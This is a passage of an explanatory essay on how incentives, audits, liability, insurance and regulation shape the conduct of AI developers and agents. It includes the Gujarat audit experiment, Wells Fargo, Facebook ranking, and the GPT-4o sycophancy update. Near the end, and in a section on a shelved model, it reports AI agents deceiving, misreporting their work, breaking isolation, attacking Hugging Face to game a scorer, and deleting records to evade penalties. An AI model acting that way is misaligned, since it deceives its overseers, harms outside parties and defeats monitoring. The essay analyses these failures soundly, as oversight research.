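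This calculation is too optimistic if the monitor has a consistent blind spot, since an agent that finds the blind spot can succeed every time. Also, if 1,000 copies of the agent each make an attempt before anyone stops them, about 100 will succeed, so operators may need to stop every copy at the first alert.

The inspection condition still applies to the staff who run AI systems. After its agents' break-ins in 2026, OpenAI began requiring engineers to use stronger guardrails when testing AI systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. An engineer tempted to skip a guardrail to save time has a job and a reputation to lose, even if the model doesn't.

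### What principal-agent theory says about AI

Principal-agent theory studies what happens when the person who delegates a task (the principal) and the person who carries it out (the agent) want different things, and the principal can't observe everything. An employer who could see all shirking could write a penalty for it into the contract. Because monitoring is imperfect, a worker may be able to keep some extra pay or leisure, which economists call an agency rent.

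Agency rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and smaller when many agents compete to do it. AI could increase these rents, because people may find it more difficult to judge the results as AI systems take on harder work. But it could also reduce them, because a company can copy an AI system far more easily than it can train another worker, so competition could be intense.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who expects AI to be radically different from the cases in this large literature should have to explain why. One reason to expect a difference is that most of the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if it can't see which one the agent chooses. The mill's owners know that a worker might skip a safety check, so they can inspect for it.

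In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody would think to inspect for this, and a model in which the principal has already thought of every action can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

Economists have built a few models in which the principal overlooks something. In one, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that make later ones worse, and ends up losing out. Critics say that such conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replies that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still a useful model. He is right that simplicity isn't a defect, but developers can't use a model of this kind to find out which dangerous action they have overlooked.

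The theory has other gaps when applied to AI. Few of its models have an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that someone can enforce the contract. Their results also depend heavily on details, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to software agents.

Agency rents don't measure what an agent later does with its gains. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, worries that AI systems could gradually gain influence while doing their jobs reasonably well, until they have more influence over the future than people do. The rent on each job could be ordinary. A developer who shares this worry should track the money, computing power and access that its agents accumulate, as well as the quality of their work.

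### Who pays the auditor? An experiment in Gujarat

A monitor's own objective can be faulty too. For example, an auditor who depends on a factory's owner for future work has a reason to report what the owner wants.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In the experiment by Duflo and her co-authors, plants under this system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

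Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

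Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking implausibly good.

| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
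|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass, though some false reporting continued. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings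 lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The inspection condition helps explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest audits made detection more likely, and the penalties were already large enough to matter. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports might have changed very little.

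The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Fixed pay alone would probably have achieved less, since plants could still have chosen a lenient auditor. Gujarat made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

### Controls at AI developers

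By 2025, nine AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had safety policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. Developers chose many of their controls voluntarily, but laws, courts and insurers can also require or reward such controls.

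OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and the model's own good behaviour matters more once it has wider access.

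OpenAI audits its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a process for reviewing serious incidents, from detection through investigation and response to external reporting.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Even when nothing goes wrong, these controls use substantial resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development.

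#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it followed human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

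Mint reports that Astra was nevertheless better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and giving up too easily. A company that looked only at completed tasks would have had good reason to release it. OpenAI's release check led it to cancel the launch at an inconvenient time, a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

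OpenAI's cancelled release is good evidence that an internal check can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, and one cancelled release doesn't show how many faulty models have passed. Many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release, so a check at the point of release would not have prevented them.

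#### Who chooses the assessors?

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its safety work. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access." In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to.

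As in Gujarat's old system, OpenAI chose its own assessors. But these assessors will publish their findings, and their reputations depend on being believed. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how any removal affects its conclusions. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to more of its staff.

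Under a system closer to the Gujarat reform, someone other than OpenAI would choose the assessors, and a second team would repeat a random sample of their tests. We don't know whether this would work as well for AI, because tests of a model's behaviour are harder to standardise than pollution readings.

### Harm that passes every check

Internal controls serve the goals of whoever runs them. If the second mill's owners limit output to 6 tonnes and the managers obey, an internal auditor will find nothing wrong, although the waste still harms the town. More careful auditing gives the owners no reason to lower the limit.

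A developer's safety review has the same weakness. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, so it may give more weight to outsiders than an ordinary company's board would. But the leaders who make the decisions also run the business. The 2025 version of the framework, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI had announced plans to rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

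The Astra case doesn't test this weakness very well, because a model that misleads its users and exceeds their instructions is bad for OpenAI's business too. A harder case would be a model that follows its users' instructions perfectly and helps them deceive other people. Its users would be satisfied and the developer would earn more. Reviewers who checked only whether the model was honest with its users and stayed within their instructions would approve it.

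## How outside penalties lead to inside controls

The second mill's owners have limited output to 6 tonnes a day because that is best for the mill. If they had to pay 4 per tonne for the harm to the town, they would lower the limit to 4 tonnes. The managers' bonus formula could still leave out the charge, because the owners pay it and can give the managers orders.

A penalty can also backfire. If a company pays only for misconduct that comes to light, its owners may prefer not to look for it.

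### When a fine discourages monitoring

American law has traditionally held companies strictly liable for crimes employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employees break company policy. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) show that this rule can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that still occurs, and the government may obtain that evidence.

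Suppose each violation by a mill's staff does 10 of harm to others (in thousands of dollars, as before).

| | No monitoring | Monitoring, same fine | Monitoring, lower fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of detecting each one | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Fine for each one detected | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Expected fines | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Harm to others | 100 | 60 | 60 |

With the same fine of 100 per violation, monitoring prevents four violations but triples the mill's expected fines. Raising the fine doesn't help, because at 200 per violation the mill would expect to pay 200 without monitoring and 600 with it.

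Securities firms deciding whether to record their brokers' phone calls must consider that the recordings could become evidence against them. Arlen and Kraakman cite Princeton Newport, a trading firm whose own records and taped calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing. An AI developer that logs everything its agents do also creates evidence that a court could use against it.

If monitoring is effective enough, a single fine can encourage it, but usually too weakly. Suppose monitoring left only one violation, with a 50% chance of detection. Expected fines would fall from 100 to 50, while harm would fall from 100 to 10. The mill would refuse to spend 60 on monitoring because it would save only 50 in fines, even though the monitoring would prevent 90 of harm.

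The problem doesn't arise with measures that prevent misconduct without making it easier to detect, such as changing a pay scheme that rewards misconduct. If a better pay scheme reduced violations from ten to six and the chance of detection stayed at 10%, expected fines would fall by 40, as much as the harm. Strict liability therefore gives companies a good reason to redesign their employees' objectives. Courts would find it hard to order the right redesign, because a scheme that rewards good performance can also reward profitable misconduct.

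### A lower fine for companies that monitor

Arlen and Kraakman propose two fines: a lower one for companies that monitor properly and report what they find, and a higher one for all others. Each fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, the fine is 10/0.1 = 100 without monitoring and 10/0.5 = 20 with it, so expected fines equal the harm in both cases. Monitoring prevents 40 in harm and therefore saves the mill 40 in expected fines, so the mill will monitor if doing so costs less than 40.

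The lower fine should not be zero. If the mill paid nothing after monitoring, it would have little reason to correct the pay scheme behind the six remaining violations.

Monitoring can also fail to deter because employees often can't tell whether anyone is watching. Suppose monitoring costs 30 and the mill announces that it will monitor. Employees believe the announcement, so only six break the rules. If the mill then secretly skips the monitoring, the chance of detection stays at 10% and its expected fines are 6 × 10% × 100 = 60. Real monitoring would bring its total cost to 90, including the lower fines. Employees who understand that the mill saves money by skipping the monitoring won't believe the announcement, so it won't deter them.

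Raising the higher fine to 200 solves the problem in this example. Skipping the monitoring would then cost an expected 120, so the mill would do what it announced. This works only if a court can later find out whether the monitoring took place, for instance by checking whether the recordings exist.

The gap between the fines also has to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile for the company. Once the mill has found a violation, reporting it costs 20 for certain. If the fine for an unreported violation is 200, hiding it costs more on average when the government has over a 10% chance of discovering it.

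By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had tried a different solution, passing laws that kept companies' internal environmental audits confidential to some degree. Companies then don't have to fear that an audit will become evidence against them, but confidentiality can also protect the employees who broke the law. Arlen and Kraakman prefer the two fines for that reason, and because confidential audits leave the chance of detection low, which means the fines would have to be very large.

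### Credit for compliance in American law

Federal judges in the United States have used guidelines based on a similar idea since 1991. A judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused, and an amount from a table. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a factor based on a culpability score. The table below gives the main adjustments to that score from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025).

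| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the crime or tolerated it | +1 to +5, depending on the company's size |
| The company obstructed justice | +3 |
| It had an effective compliance programme | −3 |
| It reported the crime promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| It cooperated and accepted responsibility, but did not report first | −2 |

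To earn the three points, a company needs written standards, a board that oversees the programme, training, audits, a way for staff to report crimes without fear of retaliation, and discipline for those who commit them. It also needs incentives that support compliance, so a bonus formula that rewards breaking the rules should count against the company. The company loses the points if it learns of a crime and unreasonably delays reporting it.

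Arlen and Kraakman found that the reward for reporting was often too small. A large company whose senior managers took part in the crime might face a fine of up to four times the base amount, and reporting would halve that maximum. Halving the fine makes reporting worthwhile only if the government has at least a 50% chance of discovering the crime without the report. For a smaller company, reporting might lower the maximum from 2.4 times the base fine to 0.4 times, a much stronger incentive.

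They also objected that a company lost all credit for its programme if a senior manager took part in the crime. The current guidelines allow an exception if the programme caught the crime first, the company reported it promptly, the head of compliance reports directly to the board, and no compliance officer was involved.

Few convicted companies earn these reductions. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) covers thirty years of sentences. Of 4,946 organisations, only 11 received credit for an effective programme, and 89.6% had no programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* lists 36 organisations whose fines judges calculated under the guidelines in the 2025 fiscal year. One had an effective programme, and none earned the credit for reporting its own crime.

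These figures can't show whether compliance programmes work. Companies with good programmes may be missing from the data because they commit fewer crimes or because prosecutors agree not to charge them. Also, 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms are less likely to have a formal programme. The figures do suggest that the reduction at sentencing matters less than what prosecutors do beforehand.

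In March 2026, the Department of Justice released its first department-wide policy on criminal cases against companies. The law firm Davis Polk explains that prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as widespread misconduct. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, a company that cooperates but narrowly misses these conditions can still have its penalty cut by 50 to 75%.

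The policy gives companies a strong reason to monitor and report, but it may weaken their reason to prevent crimes. In the mill example, a company that reported everything would pay no criminal fine for the six remaining violations. Arlen and Kraakman criticised earlier leniency policies for this reason. Lawsuits by victims could make up for some of the missing fine if the victims know who harmed them.

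### Programmes for show

A company can also adopt a compliance programme that looks good but does very little. The court wants less crime but rewards the programme, which is only a proxy for less crime.

Suppose the mill can buy a set of manuals and an online training course for 5. They don't prevent or detect anything, so there are still ten violations, each with a 10% chance of detection. If the court accepts this as a real programme, the mill pays the lower fine of 20 for each detected violation.

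| Mill's choice | Expected fines | Cost of programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Real monitoring | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Programme for show, accepted by the court | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The sham programme is by far the cheapest option for the mill, and it is worse for the town than real monitoring. The court would have to recognise it as a sham about 81% of the time to make it a bad choice for the mill. If the higher fine were 200 instead of 100, 36% would be enough. A large fine for companies without a real programme can therefore partly make up for a court's mistakes.

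Courts could also get better evidence from spot checks like those in Gujarat. An investigator could send a fake complaint through the staff hotline and see what happens to it. At an AI developer, the investigator could plant records of harmful actions in the agents' logs and count how many the monitors find.

Even the real monitoring in the example leaves six violations, and the sentencing guidelines accept that one crime doesn't prove a programme ineffective. This weakens some critics' complaint that companies get credit for programmes that have already failed. Their complaint that large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business is more serious, since a reduction in a small fine is worth very little.

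### Insurers as supervisors

The threat of damages can also lead an insurer to supervise a developer day to day. Suppose a developer worth $20 million could cause an accident costing $100 million, and spending $1 million a year on safety would cut the yearly chance of that accident from 4% to 1%.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the safety work |
|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $0.6 million |
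| Full insurance at the same premium for everyone | nothing |
| Full insurance at a premium that matches the risk | $3 million |

Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $20 million, so the work isn't worth its cost. Full insurance at a flat premium weakens the incentive further, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer inspects the developer and sets the premium at the expected loss, the work lowers the premium from $4 million to $1 million, which gives the developer good reason to do it.

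Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when insurance improves safety by more than moral hazard reduces it. Firms must already be taking too little care, which may be because they can't pay for the harm, expect a government rescue, underestimate the danger, or lose business to less careful rivals. Insurance is less likely to improve safety for small risks or for accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes the firm for these.

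The insurer must then be willing and able to reduce the risk. It can inspect the firm, make it pay part of any loss, require safety measures as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure it. Insurers can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But some have underpriced their cover to win customers, and others have encouraged firms to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information that might help someone sue them.

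Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, meet the first condition well. Trout finds that they are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident. They also have too little reason to pay for safety research, because their rivals can use the results for free. A serious accident at one company would damage the reputations of all of them, but each considers mainly its own losses.

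The second condition is much harder to meet. AI changes quickly, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Trout concludes that the market is unlikely to produce a suitable insurer by itself, and recommends that governments make developers buy cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover a few large developers. Ideally the developers would own it together, as a mutual, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' safety.

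Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it wholly owned, since the company would in effect be insuring itself. A law requiring only a small amount of cover for a wide range of risks would also do less good, because it would leave the largest losses uncovered.

The argument for insurance is therefore mostly an argument for creating a new institution, and no one has yet shown that it would work for AI. A monopoly insurer would avoid competition that drives premiums too low, but it could become complacent or charge too much. If the developers controlled it, they might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

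### Laws that require firms to manage their own risks

A government can also require internal controls directly, instead of relying on fines or insurance premiums to encourage them. Under management-based regulation, it would make the first mill study how its waste ponds might fail, write a plan to prevent this, follow the plan and keep records, instead of ordering a second wall around every pond or punishing the mill whenever a pond burst.

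In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that such laws are most useful when firms differ too much for a single technical rule and officials can't easily measure the result they want. The ponds fit the second condition. A mill that never inspects them has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a burst, so officials can learn very little about its care from a year without an accident.

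Coglianese returned to the idea with the computer scientist Colton Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), which argues that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI. As the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) summarises the reasoning, AI systems and their uses vary too much for one set of detailed rules, so the law should act as a flexible "leash" by requiring firms to manage the risks of their own systems.

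California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, follows this approach. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

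The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

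California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer could earn $5 million by skipping a test that its own framework requires. Even if California were certain to find out, a single $1 million penalty would not make the test worthwhile. The developer might still run it to protect its reputation or to avoid giving victims evidence of negligence.

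How well a management-based law works also depends on how ambitious the plan is. If a mill's plan calls for an inspection every ten years, the mill can follow it perfectly and still have dangerous ponds. SB 53 mostly holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, although outsiders can compare the published frameworks. The EU's duty to reduce risks gives officials firmer grounds for rejecting a weak plan, but they need enough expertise to recognise one.

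### Penalties inside an AI agent

A penalty on a company may also fail to change what its AI agents do.

Suppose an agent arranges waste disposal for the mill and could save 50 by hiring an illegal contractor. If it did, the mill would have a 40% chance of being caught and paying a penalty of 200. An agent that looks only for the cheapest contractor ignores the penalty, so its pass-through is zero. An agent that serves the mill's financial interests weighs the expected penalty of 80 against the saving of 50 and refuses.

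The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe points out that an agent of the second kind could also hide what it did. If deleting records cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 20 and the illegal contractor becomes the better choice. A human employee might be tempted too, but unlike the agent, the employee could personally face a lawsuit from the victim or criminal charges.

The agent already has to judge whether an action is illegal in order to work out how much the mill might owe. O'Keefe argues that making the agent refuse illegal actions would be simpler. Deleting records can change the mill's chance of paying a penalty, but the original action is still illegal.

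*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a proposal for agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. Developers would design these agents to obey the law even when users told them to break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power. An official who wants to break the law usually needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

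Today's laws impose duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. It suggests filling this legal gap by giving agents legal duties without the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for precedents in existing law, including Spanish law, and examines whether developers could build such agents.

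The technical problem may be harder than the legal one. Developers would have to train agents on examples of legal and illegal conduct, and those examples are another proxy. Like Dubiński and colleagues' models, an agent could pass a test and still misbehave in situations the test left out. The law is also often unclear, and an agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be of little use.

A reader of O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* raised a different objection. The reader argued that an AI that does what people want will follow any obviously good law anyway, so also requiring it to obey the law would add little. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it, and that agents need not follow every law.

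The objection is strongest if "what people want" means what everyone wants. An agent usually works for one person or company, and many laws exist to protect others from that person or company. Even an agent that understood the mill owners' wishes perfectly might hire the illegal contractor, because the town would suffer the harm. A legal constraint would protect the town even if the owners didn't care about it.

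A constraint to follow the law covers only what the law forbids. If the law allowed the mill to discharge waste, the agent could discharge it. If the government then taxed the waste, the agent would make sure the mill paid the tax, but it would reduce the waste only if its objective counted the tax as a cost.

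## Three cases that called for both kinds of remedy

In all three cases, the pursuit of a target harmed people who had no say in it. Bank staff chased sales goals, feeds and chatbots were tuned to win users' reactions, and AI agents tried to pass a test. Each of these mixed failures led to both internal repairs and legal action, and the order of events gives some idea of what each remedy achieved.

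### Wells Fargo's sales goals

For years Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, judged its branches by how many products they sold. A household with a current account, a credit card and a mortgage was likely to stay with the bank and bring in more profit, so products per household looked like a good proxy for a customer's value to the bank. Branch employees' bonuses, and sometimes their jobs, depended on meeting sales goals. As multitask theory would predict, they focused on what the bank counted, and some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

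In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published the results of the bank's own analysis. Staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without permission. In August 2017, a review that went back further, to 2009, raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. Both figures are estimates based on suspicious patterns in the bank's data, so they may include accounts that customers wanted but never used.

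Customers paid about $2.4 million in fees on the accounts in the first review, and some ended up with worse credit records. Those fees were worth almost nothing to a bank that earned about $23 billion in 2015, and it was paying bonuses for empty accounts, so that part was a failure of the objective. But the inflated count may also have helped the bank's owners for a time. The bank reported products per household to investors as a sign of success, and the Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2020 that it had misled them. If the figure supported the share price, the bank had less reason to examine how its staff reached it.

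#### What the fines did

The bank's first remedy was to fire employees for improper sales practices, about 5,300 of them over roughly five years. It kept the goals that rewarded those practices, even after newspaper reporters described the pressure on staff in December 2013 and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015.

On 8 September 2016, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, fined it $35 million. The bank also agreed to pay $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. The total of $185 million was about three days' profit. On 13 September, the bank announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches from January 2017, and later moved the date up to 1 October 2016.

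The fines therefore had almost no time to work alone before the goals changed. The threat of a penalty had existed for at least 16 months, since the Los Angeles suit, without ending the goals. The September fines came with publicity. Senators questioned the chief executive within two weeks, and he resigned in October. The timing makes it very likely that outside pressure ended the goals, but fines equal to three days' profit might not have done so without the scandal.

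Sales fell once the goals ended. In October 2016, customers opened 44% fewer current accounts than a year earlier and applied for half as many credit cards. Part of the drop in accounts was presumably because staff had stopped inventing them, but genuine customers were also avoiding the bank, and the totals don't separate the two causes.

An investigation for the bank's independent directors, published in April 2017, traced the misconduct to the sales culture and the way the bank managed performance. If so, the bank could have kept firing individual employees for years without solving the problem.

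In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. Unlike a fine, which a bank pays once, a cap on growth costs the bank more the longer those improvements take.

The sales goals had ended 16 months before the cap began, so the cap didn't cause that change. The cap was meant to make the bank repair the rest of its controls, which had faults that the sales goals don't explain. In December 2022, for example, the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years. The cap gave the bank a strong reason to finish the repairs, but the bank also had new managers and was under orders from other regulators, so we can't measure the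 effect of the cap alone.

### Feeds and chatbots that aim to please

Social media companies rank posts partly by how users are likely to react. Internal documents that American newspapers described in 2021 show that by 2018 Facebook gave a "like" one point, an emoji reaction about five and a substantial comment as much as 30. Facebook meant the scores to favour contact between friends and family, but angry reactions earned the extra points too. In 2019 the company's researchers confirmed that posts attracting many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse.

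In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight it gave angry reactions when ranking posts to zero. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. Facebook apparently gave up nothing it valued, so this part of the harm came from a flawed objective that it could fix in its own interest.

A bigger redesign can reduce a company's revenue. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes barely changed over three months, so the experiment doesn't show that this redesign would help users or the public. But less time on a platform means less advertising revenue, which gives its owner a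 reason to refuse even a redesign that would help them.

#### The suits against social media companies

More than 40 American states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023. In its suits against Meta and TikTok, the California Department of Justice claims that the companies deliberately design their platforms to addict young people for profit. If so, the companies' measure works as they intend, and the harm to young users is an externality.

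Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings in September 2024, nearly a year after the states sued. The suits may have prompted this, but Meta had also faced years of criticism from parents and Congress.

The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube disputed the findings. The New Mexico award equals a little over two days of Meta's 2024 profit, but thousands of similar claims were pending, so the company's expected bill is much larger than these two awards.

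#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a chatbot and corrected it much faster. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its account of the error, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Trials looked good because users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it. It later promised to run such tests and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

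No court or regulator forced the withdrawal. Users had mocked the update in public, and an assistant that praises bad ideas isn't much use, so OpenAI had its own reasons to act.

The best-known lawsuit came four months later. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide accused OpenAI of putting profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Their son died two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. Withdrawing it couldn't address their complaint either, because OpenAI only went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

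In early September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. The same week, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company that it was falling short on safety. The lawsuit and the reports of deaths came before the redesign, and the timing suggests that they hastened it. OpenAI said it was working with experts to strengthen existing safeguards.

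Some users wanted to keep the agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. For these customers, approval was no longer a poor proxy for what they wanted. But some of the possible victims aren't customers, so they can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. Newsmax, for example, mentions a report that ChatGPT fuelled a man's paranoia before he killed his mother and himself.

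At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They say the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes a complaint that the parental controls are inadequate. OpenAI says it has built a more protective mode for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and ways for parents to monitor use.

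These claims remain allegations. In related cases, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families. After the first of those families sued, but before the settlement, Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR.

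The agents were trying to pass the test, but many of them had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Within hours, the agents could produce the right answers without solving the problems. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found each answer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack gained them nothing, and they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

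This is an unusual kind of objective failure. OpenAI used a score to measure what its models could do, but the agents acted on their own mistaken idea of how that score worked. OpenAI therefore could not have predicted their conduct from its scoring rules alone.

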